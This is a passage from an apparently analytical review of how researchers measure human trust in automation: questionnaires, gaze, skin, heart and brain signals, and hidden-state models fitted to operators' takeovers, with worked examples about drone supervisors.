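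Ranes and colleagues reasonably conclude that questionnaires alone are a poor guide to use. They also call for trust measures that "capture behavior rather than belief". Their own results are a reason for caution here, because a measure based on these aviators' use would mostly reflect the task and the workload.

### When the two move separately

A larger experiment shows more directly how a single trust rating can fail to predict behaviour. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss collisions or to give false alarms. Earlier experiments had left open whether people reacted differently to false alarms simply because they were more noticeable, so the researchers made both kinds of mistake equally noticeable.

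Missed collisions and false alarms reduced trust by a similar amount, but people complied more with the aid that missed collisions and relied more on the aid that gave false alarms. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance predicts this pattern. Two supervisors could therefore give the same trust rating and respond quite differently to the next alarm, so a company would also need to know which kind of mistake they expected.

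In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability either rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50. Trust declined in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. Trust did increase in a further group, whose aid improved from 70 to 100 per cent. They conclude that people have difficulty regaining trust after using a very unreliable system.

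In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the task with a direct measure of dependence. The 80 people in their analysis answered before and after seeing the aid's recommendation, so the researchers could calculate a switch rate. Participants also rated their trust every ten trials.

This time trust didn't change detectably in either group. Switching tended to increase as the aid improved and decrease as it got worse. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Holland and colleagues interpret this as dependence changing independently of trust.

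Another possible explanation doesn't require people to have noticed how reliable the aid is. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70 per cent of the time. She tends to feel less sure when she is wrong, so when the aid disagrees with her, she switches 40 per cent of the time if her first answer was wrong and 20 per cent of the time if it was right. These rates stay the same however reliable the aid is.

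- With a perfect aid, the two disagree only when she is wrong, so she switches in 40 per cent of disagreements.
- With an aid that is right half the time, 100 trials produce 15 disagreements in which she is wrong and 35 in which she is right. She switches 6 + 7 = 13 times out of 50, or 26 per cent.

Her switch rate rises from 26 to 40 per cent as the aid improves, although neither her trust nor her way of deciding has changed. The numbers are invented, but the change is similar in size to the one Holland and colleagues observed. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing trials on which people were equally sure of their first answers.

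### Explaining the gap

Poor questionnaires are an obvious suspect. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with anything else, and there is a standard formula for how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*a* × *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the consistency of the two measures, from 0 to 1. If a trust scale has a consistency of 0.9 and a record of use has a consistency of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation of about 0.22. If both were 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.30. Random error could therefore make a strong relationship look as weak as the one Patton found only if the measures were extremely unreliable.

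The formula doesn't help if a questionnaire consistently measures the wrong thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that trust scales don't all measure the same attitude. A standard questionnaire would at least make experiments easier to compare. *Human-Machine Teaming Optimization* (Hieronymus, 2023), a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, develops one with eight questions covering four aspects of trust. Hieronymus used answers from 145 people to choose the questions and answers from another 168 to check how the questions fitted together. Neither step tests whether people with high scores use automation more.

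Noise in behaviour is easier to reduce, because researchers can observe people for longer. The aviators had only four chances to delegate each task, whereas a drone company's log may contain thousands of decisions by each supervisor. If the correlation stayed low over several months of similar shifts, the company could rule out chance variation in behaviour as the main reason.

A mismatch between the question and the action seems a more serious problem. The aviators rated the automation as a whole, but they delegated resource management more than twice as often as system monitoring, so one rating can't predict both. They also gave the rating after the trial, when they had already made their choices. Asking a supervisor about the landing software just before she decides whether to use it should work better than asking about "the system" at the end of her shift. But asking often isn't enough,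 since Holland and colleagues collected 31 ratings from each person and still found that trust stayed level while switching changed.

Even well-matched measures can disagree because an attitude is only one cause of an action. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task can lower trust in automation while increasing dependence on it. Trust falls because the automation makes more mistakes, but people also find the task harder and may rely more on the automation because they doubt they can manage without it, even when they would perform better alone.

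Patton's own experiments support this explanation. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the task harder didn't change how much they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In a task of spotting hostile ships, use did differ between the easiest and hardest levels. In a further experiment, perceived workload affected use. Trust helped explain what people did, but only alongside their view of their own abilities and of the task.

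The best-supported explanation is that trust and use are different things, though mismatched questions probably make the gap look larger than it is. An experiment could estimate how much larger by asking supervisors about one function immediately before they choose whether to use it, while holding workload constant and recording their self-confidence. If the correlation rose well above 0.15 after the researchers controlled for self-confidence, better questions and controls would be worth the effort. If it didn't, even a very good trust questionnaire would help little in predicting which supervisors will step in.

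## Gaze and bodily signals

A log can record that a supervisor did not intervene with a drone, but not whether she watched it the whole time. An operator who trusts a system should feel less need to check it, so researchers have used eye trackers to estimate trust from where people look. Others have used sensors that record changes in the skin, heart and brain. Both methods collect data continuously, without asking the operator anything.

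### Turning looks into numbers

Analysts usually divide the operator's screen into areas of interest, such as one panel for each drone, and work out when she looks at each one. Suppose two supervisors each spend 90 seconds of a ten-minute period looking at the same drone's panel.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the panel | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Number of glances | 30 | 10 |
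| Average length of a glance | 3 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Average return time | 17 seconds | 51 seconds |

Return time is how long a supervisor looks away from the drone before looking back. Both supervisors spend the same share of time watching the drone (percent dwell time), but B's return time is typically three times as long. An analyst who used only percent dwell time would infer equal trust.

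Cui, Sato and colleagues, in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, add two measures of how unpredictable a person's gaze is. Stationary gaze entropy describes how widely she spreads her looks. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that she is looking at area *i*, then:

stationary entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

With three panels, stationary gaze entropy is 1.58 bits if a supervisor looks at each equally often, and 0.92 bits if she gives one panel 80 per cent of her looks and the others 10 per cent each. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict which panel she will look at next from the one she is looking at now. If she always checks the three panels in the same order, her stationary entropy is the highest possible but her transition entropy is zero.

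All these measures depend on which area counts as the automated system. A driver who trusts her car's automation may look less at the road and more at a film on the dashboard screen. If the analyst counted that screen as part of the system, gaze at the system would increase with trust.

### Do people look less at systems they trust?

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments to test whether people look less at automation they trust. People who rated the automation's performance higher looked less often at the task it was helping with. Ratings for process and purpose, the other two of Lee and See's three categories, had no such relationship. This seems reasonable, since a supervisor usually checks a drone's panel to see how well it is flying, not what its designers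 intended.

A single experiment can miss a modest relationship, so it helps to combine several. Suppose, for illustration, that the true correlation is −0.3 and every experiment has 40 participants. Each experiment would have about a 47 per cent chance of detecting the relationship, so roughly half would miss it. Counting how many experiments detected it could then make the findings look contradictory, even though the relationship was equally strong in all of them. Combining three such experiments would raise the chance of detection to about 90 per cent.

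The meta-analysis result may also not hold for other kinds of work, because it combined experiments from one research group that all used a system-monitoring task. An experiment that used a single overall trust score could miss a relationship that exists only for performance. However, *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 study of automated driving that found a strong relationship between a single trust question and how often drivers monitored the system.

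Trust and looking can also move in opposite directions over time. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do a tracking task over three sessions while monitoring gauges with the help of a signalling system that was 70 per cent reliable. Over the sessions, their trust in the system's performance rose and they looked at the gauges less. The theory predicts this, but practice could have contributed to both changes. People who have learned to read a gauge quickly don't need to look at it for as long, whether or not they trust the system.

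### Why looking is ambiguous

Operators also look away from a system because they are busy. *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust* (Sato, 2020) describes earlier research in which a harder tracking task made people look less at an automated monitoring system and trust it less. The suggested explanation is that they saw too little of the system's behaviour to judge it accurately. An analyst who interpreted less looking as more trust would have been wrong in this case.

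Trust may reduce looking, while too little looking may reduce trust. If both happen in the same experiment, the overall correlation could be close to zero even though trust and looking affect each other.

The operator's other tasks influence gaze in more complicated ways. Cui and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 40 students tracked a moving target, monitored gauges with a 70 per cent reliable aid and answered radio messages. When the tracking was harder, transition entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19, because the students concentrated on the target. Entropy was 0.22 for students who received 16 messages and 0.19 for those who received 4. Both changes gave the students more to do but had opposite effects on entropy, while the aid's reliability stayed the same.

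People tend to look at things that stand out, that they expect to change and that matter to the task. A supervisor who trusts two drones equally may still watch one closely because its camera shows a street festival, or because company rules require her to watch every landing. She may ignore the other because it is flying over an empty field.

Conclusions about trust can depend heavily on how researchers interpret gaze. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a US Army experiment in which 24 aviators performed four tasks at once. In some trials the system suggested automating a task, and the aviator decided. In others it took over tasks and handed them back without asking. The researchers assumed that watching an automated task showed a lack of trust. Dwell time on the fuel-management task while it was automated averaged about 26 per cent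 when the system forced the changes, and 13 per cent when the aviators had a choice.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that forced changes undermine trust, and that gaze was more sensitive to this than a questionnaire, which showed no detectable difference. Another explanation is that an aviator who may get a task back at any moment has good reason to monitor it, however well the automation is doing. The questionnaire may have shown no difference because the aviators trusted the system about equally in both cases. The result is also fairly fragile, since only fuel management, of the four tasks, differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and it barely reached significance (p = .049).

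Gaze data can be useful for safety even when it is a poor measure of trust. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, and only 34 per cent correctly identified the one occasion when the automation missed something. After a failure like this, eye tracking can help distinguish people who never looked at the right feed from those who looked but didn't notice the problem. The first group might need a better reminder to check, and the second a clearer display.

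### Skin, heart and brain

Skin conductance, also called galvanic skin response, is how easily a small electric current passes across the skin. It rises with arousal, the body's general state of alertness, because the nervous system then makes people sweat slightly. People can't consciously control this sweating, so a supervisor who wants to please her employer can't simply choose a reading that suggests more trust.

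But people become aroused for many reasons. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, note that researchers have also used skin conductance to measure stress, anxiety and mental workload. They cite a text-chat experiment in which both trust and workload affected it. If a supervisor's skin conductance rises when a drone meets a gust, she may distrust the drone. She may also trust it completely and be worried about the people below, or be dealing with an angry customer on the phone.

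Heart activity and pupil size have similar problems. Vogl and colleagues recorded both, but used them as signs of workload and left them out of their trust measures. Pupils also respond to light, so the researchers had to record separate baselines for the displays they compared. Neither signal differed detectably between the experimental conditions after correction for multiple comparisons.

The Army researchers had hoped for automation that would respond to an operator's mental state, but they considered current physiological monitoring too "noisy, individualized, and context-dependent" for that. Their system instead estimated workload from the tasks the aviator was doing. A drone company could similarly estimate workload by counting alerts and phone calls, which would be much easier than asking its supervisors to wear sensors.

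Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Some earlier trust researchers averaged the brain's responses to many repetitions of the same event. Averaging removes much of the random activity but requires a repeated, clearly timed event. A supervisor's loss of confidence in a drone may have no clear starting point, so Akash and colleagues tried to estimate trust from one second of data at a time.

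### An early trust sensor

Akash and colleagues asked people to imagine driving a car with an obstacle sensor. In each trial the sensor reported either an obstacle or a clear road, the participant pressed "trust" or "distrust", and the screen showed whether that choice was correct. The sensor was always right in reliable trials and right half the time in faulty ones. The researchers analysed the first 40 trials, in which each participant had one block of reliable trials and one of faulty trials.

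Usable EEG recordings came from 45 of the 48 participants. The researchers also recorded skin conductance from two fingers. They divided the data between each sensor report and the participant's response into one-second windows, about 129 per person. They calculated 149 features from each window, such as the strength of brain activity in a particular frequency band. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, then used some of these features to label each window "trust" or "distrust".

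The classifiers were right 71 per cent of the time on average with the same 12 features for everyone. Choosing features separately for each person raised the average to 79 per cent, with individual results from 62 to 100 per cent. Judging from the published averages, between 55 and 59 per cent of the windows were labelled "distrust", so a classifier that always answered "distrust" would have been right about that often.

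The higher figure is probably too optimistic because the researchers chose each person's features using the same data on which they tested the classifier. A fairer figure is 73 per cent, from 12 people whose data the researchers hadn't used to choose the common features. Even then, they trained a separate classifier on each person's data, so the experiment doesn't show that a company could put a headset on a new supervisor and immediately measure her trust.

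Another problem is that neighbouring windows overlapped by half a second and the researchers assigned them to training and test sets at random, so many test windows shared data with training windows. Because the reliable and faulty trials came in separate blocks, anything that changed during the session, such as tiredness or the contact between an electrode and the scalp, could also have helped the classifier tell them apart. Varying the order of the blocks between participants doesn't solve this, because the researchers trained each classifier on only one person's data. Testing on later blocks, or on another day, would have been much more convincing.

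### The label is an assumption

The most important question about any trust classifier is where its labels came from. Akash and colleagues labelled every window from a reliable trial "trust" and every window from a faulty trial "distrust". They had some grounds for this, since participants in a separate online sample had mostly pressed "trust" in reliable trials and "distrust" in faulty ones. But some labels would be wrong if a participant was suspicious during reliable trials or took several faulty trials to lose trust.

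The classifiers learned to detect whether a person was working with a reliable or a faulty sensor, and these two situations differed in more than trust. With a faulty sensor, people had to guess and often found out they were wrong, which is probably harder and more frustrating. Akash and colleagues note that other researchers have linked the brain regions behind several of their chosen features to workload, anxiety and problem complexity. The participants also had little to lose, since they received an hourly wage and a mistake in the imaginary car produced only the word "incorrect".

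The Army experiment on forced and voluntary changes of control has the same difficulty, although its testing method was better. Vogl and colleagues trained a classifier on their trust measures, which combined gaze, questionnaire scores and use of automation. It correctly identified whether changes of control were voluntary or forced 74 per cent of the time in aviators whose data had not been used for training. This is good evidence that the measures differed between the two conditions, but much weaker evidence that trust did.

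Using questionnaire answers as labels would bring the classifier closer to measuring the operator's attitude, but it would also reproduce the questionnaire's errors. Suppose the questionnaire correctly identifies whether an operator trusts the system 80 per cent of the time. A classifier that matched its answers perfectly would score 100 per cent but be wrong about trust one time in five, while one that detected trust perfectly would score only 80 per cent. Designers comparing the two scores might therefore reject the more accurate classifier.

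Systematic mistakes in the labels do more damage than random ones, which partly cancel out when a classifier learns from many examples. If supervisors give higher trust ratings when their employer can see the answers, a classifier will learn to predict the inflated ratings. Collecting more data or adding a heart monitor would only help it predict those ratings more accurately.

Walker and colleagues similarly warn that many trust measures may capture "unrelated constructs", and recommend that researchers evaluate construct validity before choosing one. A measure can meet other criteria and still lack construct validity. In *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024), Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues had scientists rate the quality of research on questionnaires, behavioural measures and physiological measures, and had military pilots rate how suitable the measures were for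 use in flight. They recommended 28 measures, recommended 23 with caution and rejected 6. Pilots are well placed to judge whether they could fly with a sensor on, but not whether its signal represents trust. The researchers also call for tests in operational settings.

A stronger test of a trust sensor would change trust while keeping the work the same. For example, researchers could give two groups of supervisors different information about a drone's record, then have them watch identical flights under the same workload. They would still need a questionnaire to confirm that the information had changed trust. If a classifier trained in an earlier experiment could tell the two groups apart, task difficulty and the drone's mistakes would be unlikely explanations. The researchers could then double the workload without changing the information, to check that the classifier didn't label busy supervisors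 as distrustful.

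## Statistical models that infer trust from actions

A supervisor's takeovers depend on her trust in her drones and on many other things. Some researchers therefore model how trust would affect her actions, then use the model to infer her trust from the log of those actions. They treat trust as a hidden state that changes when the system succeeds or fails and alters the chance of each action. If a drone recovers from three gusts in a row, the supervisor's trust should rise, and she should be less likely to take over at the fourth.

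### How a hidden-state model works

These models have four parts:

- The state is the operator's trust at each moment. Some models allow only "high" and "low", and others allow any number on a scale.
- The update rule describes how trust changes after each success, failure or takeover.
- The action rule gives the chance of each action at each level of trust.
- Estimation means finding the numbers in the two rules that make the logged actions most probable, and then using them to work out how much the operator probably trusted the system at each moment.

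In symbols, write *T*ₜ for trust at time *t*, *a*ₜ for the operator's action, *o*ₜ for the outcome and *x*ₜ for the situation, such as the strength of the wind. The bar means "given":

- update rule: P(*T*ₜ₊₁ | *T*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)
- action rule: P(*a*ₜ | *T*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a supervisor's trust is high. In a gust, she takes over 5 per cent of the time if her trust is high and 60 per cent of the time if it is low. A gust comes and she takes over. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

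P(high | takeover) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60) = 0.25

One takeover has cut the probability that the operator has high trust from 0.80 to 0.25. If the operator had left the drone alone, the probability would have risen to about 0.90. The update rule then adjusts the probability for what the drone did next. If the drone failed, and a failure turns high trust into low trust 30 per cent of the time, 0.90 would fall to about 0.63.

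The analyst doesn't know figures like 5 and 60 per cent in advance. A common method is to guess them, calculate the probable trust at each moment, use that to improve the guesses, and repeat until the fit stops improving. The hidden state isn't necessarily trust, because it will reflect anything that lasts from one gust to the next and affects takeovers, which could include tiredness. Researchers usually just call the state with fewer takeovers "high trust".

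### The takeover model of 2021

In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) modelled when people take control from an automated car. In an online study, 100 people watched videos of the car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Each person saw nine incidents, three of each kind, and said each time whether they would take over. They then watched either the car, which never crashed, or a human driver deal with the incident, and answered four questions about trust. The researchers averaged the answers into a rating from 1 to 7.

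The update rule sets the next level of trust to α times the current level, plus β, with some random variation. Each of the six combinations of incident and decision has its own α and β. Trust tended to rise when people left the car in charge, and to stay level or fall when they took over.

The action rule uses payoffs that the researchers chose:

| Incident | Car copes | Car fails | Person drives |
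|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3 | −9 | 0 |
| Obstacle | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Truck | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Write *b* for the person's belief that the car will cope, from 0 to 1, *s* for the payoff if it does and *f* for the payoff if it fails. Then:

P(leaving the car in charge) = S(*b*·*s* + (1 − *b*)·*f*), where S(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

S is the logistic function, which turns any score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50 per cent and a score of 3 becomes 95 per cent. Somebody who is 90 per cent sure that the car will stop for a pedestrian has a score of 1.8 and leaves the car in charge 86 per cent of the time. Somebody who is 70 per cent sure has a score of −0.6 and leaves it in charge 35 per cent of the time.

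Sheng and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one in which *b* is a constant for each kind of incident, the same for everybody, and one in which *b* increases with trust. They judged the fit by log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to people's actual choices. A figure closer to zero is better. The version with trust scored −359.37 and the one without scored −446.83. If those totals cover all 900 decisions, the typical probability given to a person's actual choice was 67 per cent with trust and 61 per cent without.

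The improvement is real but could have several sources. The researchers measured the fit on the same data they had used to estimate the model, which favours the more flexible version. The version without trust also treats everyone as identical, so the version with trust may fit better mainly because it accounts for some people taking over more than others, perhaps because they like driving. A fairer comparison would have used a model without trust that gave each person a constant tendency to take over. Because the data included trust ratings, the comparison shows that ratings help predict what people say they would do, which is different from inferring trust from actions.

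The chosen payoffs also limit what the model can predict. Because the score can only lie between 0 and 1, the payoffs for the truck imply that even somebody with complete faith in the car should take over 27 per cent of the time. When Sheng and colleagues later put 22 people in a driving simulator, none took over for the truck. If the model were right, that would happen about once in a thousand experiments.

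The simulator experiment tested route planning. Half the participants followed a route planned with the trust model, on which they encountered the truck first and the pedestrian last. The other half followed a route that began with the pedestrian. The first group took over less and earned more points on the researchers' payoff scale. Starting with the truck, the easier incident, seems to have helped, but the result doesn't show whether it built trust or gave people time to get used to the simulator.

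### Two operators who look the same

The takeover model gives driving by hand a value of 0 for everyone. Sheng and colleagues chose this to favour letting people do other things in the car, but people differ in how much they like to be in control. Let *m* be the value to the operator of doing the task by hand. The action rule becomes:

P(relying) = S(*b*·*s* + (1 − *b*)·*f* − *m*)

A driver may be 90 per cent sure that the car will stop for the pedestrian but enjoy driving enough to have an *m* of 1.8. Her score is then 0, so she takes control half the time. An analyst who assumes that *m* is 0 will conclude that she is only 75 per cent sure.

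The same thing can happen with two drone supervisors. Suppose both value a drone's recovery from a gust at 10 and a failure at −10. The first supervisor thinks the drone is 90 per cent reliable but values flying by hand at 5. The second thinks it is 70 per cent reliable and values flying by hand at 1.

| | First supervisor | Second supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Believed reliability (*b*) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
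| Value of flying by hand (*m*) | 5 | 1 |
| Score when failure costs 10 | 9 − 1 − 5 = 3 | 7 − 3 − 1 = 3 |
| Chance of relying | 95% | 95% |
| Score when failure costs 20 | 9 − 2 − 5 = 2 | 7 − 6 − 1 = 0 |
| Chance of relying | 88% | 50% |

While the loss from a failure is 10, their logs look the same apart from chance. More data wouldn't help, because even a million gusts would only let us estimate the score of 3 more precisely. Any pair of values for which *m* = 20*b* − 13 gives that score, including a reliability of 0.8 with an *m* of 3. Statisticians call this an identification problem, which means that different values of the unknown quantities imply the same distribution of data.

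An analyst can tell the two supervisors apart by changing the stakes. Raising the penalty for a failure from 10 to 20 lowers each score by 10 × (1 − *b*). The first supervisor's score falls by 1, so her *b* must be 0.9, and the second's falls by 3, so hers must be 0.7. The analyst can then work out *m* from either score.

This takes a fair amount of data, because when people nearly always rely on the system, a few chance takeovers can change an estimate a lot. With 100 gusts at each level of stakes, the standard error of *b* (the typical size of the error in its estimate) would be about 0.05 for either supervisor, which is small enough to tell 0.9 from 0.7. With 20 gusts at each level, the standard error would be more than 0.1, and the two estimates could easily come out in the wrong order.

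### What varying the stakes leaves open

The calculation assumes that the supervisors have the same attitude to risk. A third supervisor might believe the drone is 90 per cent reliable and value flying by hand at 3, but count every loss three times as much. Her score is 9 − 3 − 3 = 3 when the loss from a failure is 10, and 9 − 6 − 3 = 0 when it is 20. She therefore relies on the drone 95 and 50 per cent of the time, the same as the second supervisor, and an analyst would put her belief at 0.7 instead of 0.9.

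Philosophers and economists have studied this problem since Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s to measure people's beliefs by the bets they accept. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, points out that the odds people accept can differ from their beliefs when they are sensitive to risk, and shows how to measure their attitude to risk as well. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes a related remedy, adding choices with known odds. A company could tell its supervisors that a simulated drone fails in exactly 10 per cent of gusts and see how often they leave it alone. If the supervisors believe this figure, they all have the same *b*, so the remaining differences must come from how they value the outcomes and flying by hand.

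Even this assumes that a given payoff is worth the same whatever happens. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) describes a woman betting on whether her husband will recover from an illness. Money may mean more or less to her if he dies, so her bets don't reveal how likely she thinks he is to recover. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) also concludes that such choices cannot identify beliefs by themselves. This is less of a problem for drone supervisors, because a bonus for a good landing is probably worth about the same to them either way. It would be more of a problem for anyone who thought they might lose their job over a crash.

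The calculation also needs *m* to stay the same when the stakes change, which is harder to arrange. A supervisor who takes over might crash the drone herself. Write *c* for her belief that she will succeed by hand. If a crash costs the same whoever is flying, then *m* = *c*·*s* + (1 − *c*)·*f*, and the whole score simplifies to:

(*b* − *c*) × (*s* − *f*)

Now only the difference between *b* and *c* matters. A supervisor with beliefs of 0.9 about the drone and 0.75 about herself will behave exactly like one with beliefs of 0.7 and 0.55, whatever the penalty for a crash. Both rely on the drone 95 per cent of the time if a failure scores −10, and 99 per cent of the time if it scores −20. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence as a classic view of delegation. It has the same limit, because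 an analyst can infer from actions alone which of the two is greater, and perhaps by how much, but not the level of either.

In ordinary work, a crash over a busy street usually has the same consequences whether the drone or the supervisor was flying, so comparing flights over streets with flights over fields won't separate trust in the drone from self-confidence. Researchers can better separate the two in a simulator by penalising only the drone's failures, or by having supervisors fly by hand and estimate their own success rate.

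People may also differ in how sharply they respond to the same difference in value. A supervisor with a *b* of 0.8 and an *m* of 0 whose scores are all halved would rely on the system 95 and 88 per cent of the time, the same as the first supervisor in the table. Researchers could tell the two apart by also changing the reward for success. If the reward fell from 10 to 5 while the penalty for failure was 10, the first supervisor would rely on the system 18 per cent of the time and the less responsive one 73 per cent.

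### Models fitted to actions alone

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) estimated trust without trust ratings. The data came from 196 people who searched buildings for gunmen in an online game. Before each search, a robot that was right 70 per cent of the time recommended light or heavy armour. The researchers varied the robot's transparency by having it give its conclusion alone, with a sensor reading, or with both a sensor reading and thermal images.

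The model has two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. Trust affects only compliance, and workload affects only response time. In the fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot 97.87 per cent of the time, and people with low trust disagree 99.71 per cent of the time. The trust state is therefore almost the same as compliance. A single agreement at the first building raises the probability of high trust from 87 to more than 99.9 per cent.

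The stakes could also make trust appear to change when it had not. Searching in light armour took 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen, while searching in heavy armour always took 7 seconds. Gunmen were present half the time, so there was still a 30 per cent chance of meeting them when the robot recommended light armour, and following that advice took 9 seconds on average. Somebody who knew the robot's exact accuracy and had no other evidence should therefore have worn heavy armour every time, accepting every recommendation of heavy armour and rejecting every recommendation of light armour. The model would have recorded her trust as repeatedly rising and falling, even though her opinion of the robot had not changed.

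After a recommendation of heavy armour, the estimated chance of moving to or staying in high trust was always above 91 per cent. Akash and colleagues call this over-trust but also describe it as conservative behaviour. Caution seems the simpler explanation. The action rule has no term for payoffs, so the model can only represent a change in the stakes as a change in trust.

To test the model, the researchers ran two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people, in which a controller chose the robot's transparency from its running estimates of trust and workload. Decision quality and speed both fell between their levels under constant low and constant high transparency. Being able to choose a point in between can be useful, but these results are only weak evidence that the estimates were accurate.

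Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, went further by checking the hidden state against what people said. They fitted their model to the actions of 33 students who supervised a simulated robot as it took objects from grocery shelves. Each student did 71 trials, some with obstacles in the way. The robot either tried to take the object itself, in which case the student could interrupt, or asked the student to do it by remote control.

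In the difficult trials, students left the robot alone 94 per cent of the time when their estimated trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. In the easy trials the figures were 100 and 97 per cent, so an easy trial gives almost no information about trust. A success at a difficult task turned low trust into high trust 64 per cent of the time, while a success at an easy one never did. The model estimates that a robot wins back trust 13 per cent of the time by asking for help with a difficult task, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could well be zero.

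The students also rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each shelf, and the researchers didn't use these ratings to fit the model. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with the rating. Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that the hidden state is "isomorphic" to reported trust, meaning the two have the same structure. This is better evidence than most such models have, but the conclusion is too strong. Medians don't show how far the estimates were from individual ratings, and the estimates varied a lot in the middle of the scale. Nobody gave a rating below 3, so the ratings can't be used to test whether the model detects real distrust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reports a similar match for a delivery robot, again using medians, after averaging ratings and estimates over three trials.

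The students' actions may also contribute little to the match. The researchers' formula updates the estimate mainly according to whether the robot succeeded, and actions affect it only because the model counts every interruption as a bad experience. People's ratings presumably fall when a robot drops things, so an estimate based on the robot's record will fall too, even if it contains almost no information about the particular person.

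In a second experiment with 18 people, a robot that asked for help with difficult objects whenever estimated trust was low earned a median score of 84, against 69 for a robot that never asked. The model was useful, but the robot only needed a prediction of when the person was likely to interrupt it. The higher score therefore does not show that the hidden state in the model was trust rather than, for example, patience.

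### One model for everybody, or several

Most of these models use the same parameter values for every operator. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) examined whether sorting supervisors into groups would work better. Fifty-one people supervised a simulated team of robots searching for survivors, choosing how widely the robots spread out. Participants reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused to prompt them if they hadn't reported for 45 seconds. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second.

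In this model, a person's next level of trust depends on their current level and on how well the search is going, with separate parameters for when it is going well and when it is going badly. The model can therefore represent people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. The researchers found three groups, which they called ambivalent (59 per cent of people), pessimistic (33 per cent) and optimistic (8 per cent, or about four people).

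Williams and colleagues compared the models by the error for the worst-predicted person. This error was lower in each of the three groups than when one model covered everybody, so grouping helped at least the person whom the single model predicted worst. In the pessimistic and optimistic groups, it was also lower than when each person had their own model. The researchers suggest the individual models fitted the quirks of the first session too closely. That is plausible, but the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51, whichever model is used. Comparing average errors for the same people under each model would have been a fairer test.

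The model predicts what supervisors will report about their trust, so it avoids the problem of inferring trust from actions. It could let a company ask its supervisors less often. But its numbers are hard to interpret. For the pessimistic group, predicted trust falls after a search that finds more survivors, which may only mean that these people judged the robots by something else.

People can also differ in whether trust affects their actions at all. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a separate model to each of 16 people in a driving simulator, using their reported trust, perceived risk and workload. In the model, a driver uses the automation if her trust or workload is above her personal threshold for it, or if her perceived risk is below her threshold for risk. For most drivers whose data the model fitted well,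 trust, perceived risk or a combination of the two determined whether they used the automation. Two drivers could therefore switch the automation off at the same roadworks, one because she had lost trust in it and the other because the road looked dangerous.

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) used a similar experiment to predict whether drivers would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later. Its method estimates a range for each hidden state instead of a single value, and narrows that range using the driver's actions and occasional ratings. The score is the chance that a random moment when the driver was using the automation had received a higher predicted probability of use than a random moment when the driver wasn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The method averaged 0.74 to 0.82, depending on how far ahead it predicted, compared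 with 0.67 to 0.68 for a model that received no new information during the test.

The researchers compared this model with one other, but not with the simple rule that a driver will keep doing what she is doing now, which might predict well over 15 seconds. They also had to leave out three of their 20 drivers because those three never switched the automation on or off while the model was learning. A drone company would have the same difficulty with supervisors who hardly ever take over, including those who trust their drones too much.

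### Predicting actions and measuring trust

A model can predict people's actions accurately without representing trust. In the grocery experiment, students interrupted the robot in 0.6 per cent of its easy attempts and 18 per cent of its difficult ones, so a model that always predicted no interruption would have been right about 93 per cent of the time. Two models can also predict equally well while giving different accounts of trust. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) studied how people come to trust virtual advisers. Its data could not distinguish a model in which people trust whoever agrees with them from one in which agreement counts for more when they are confident.

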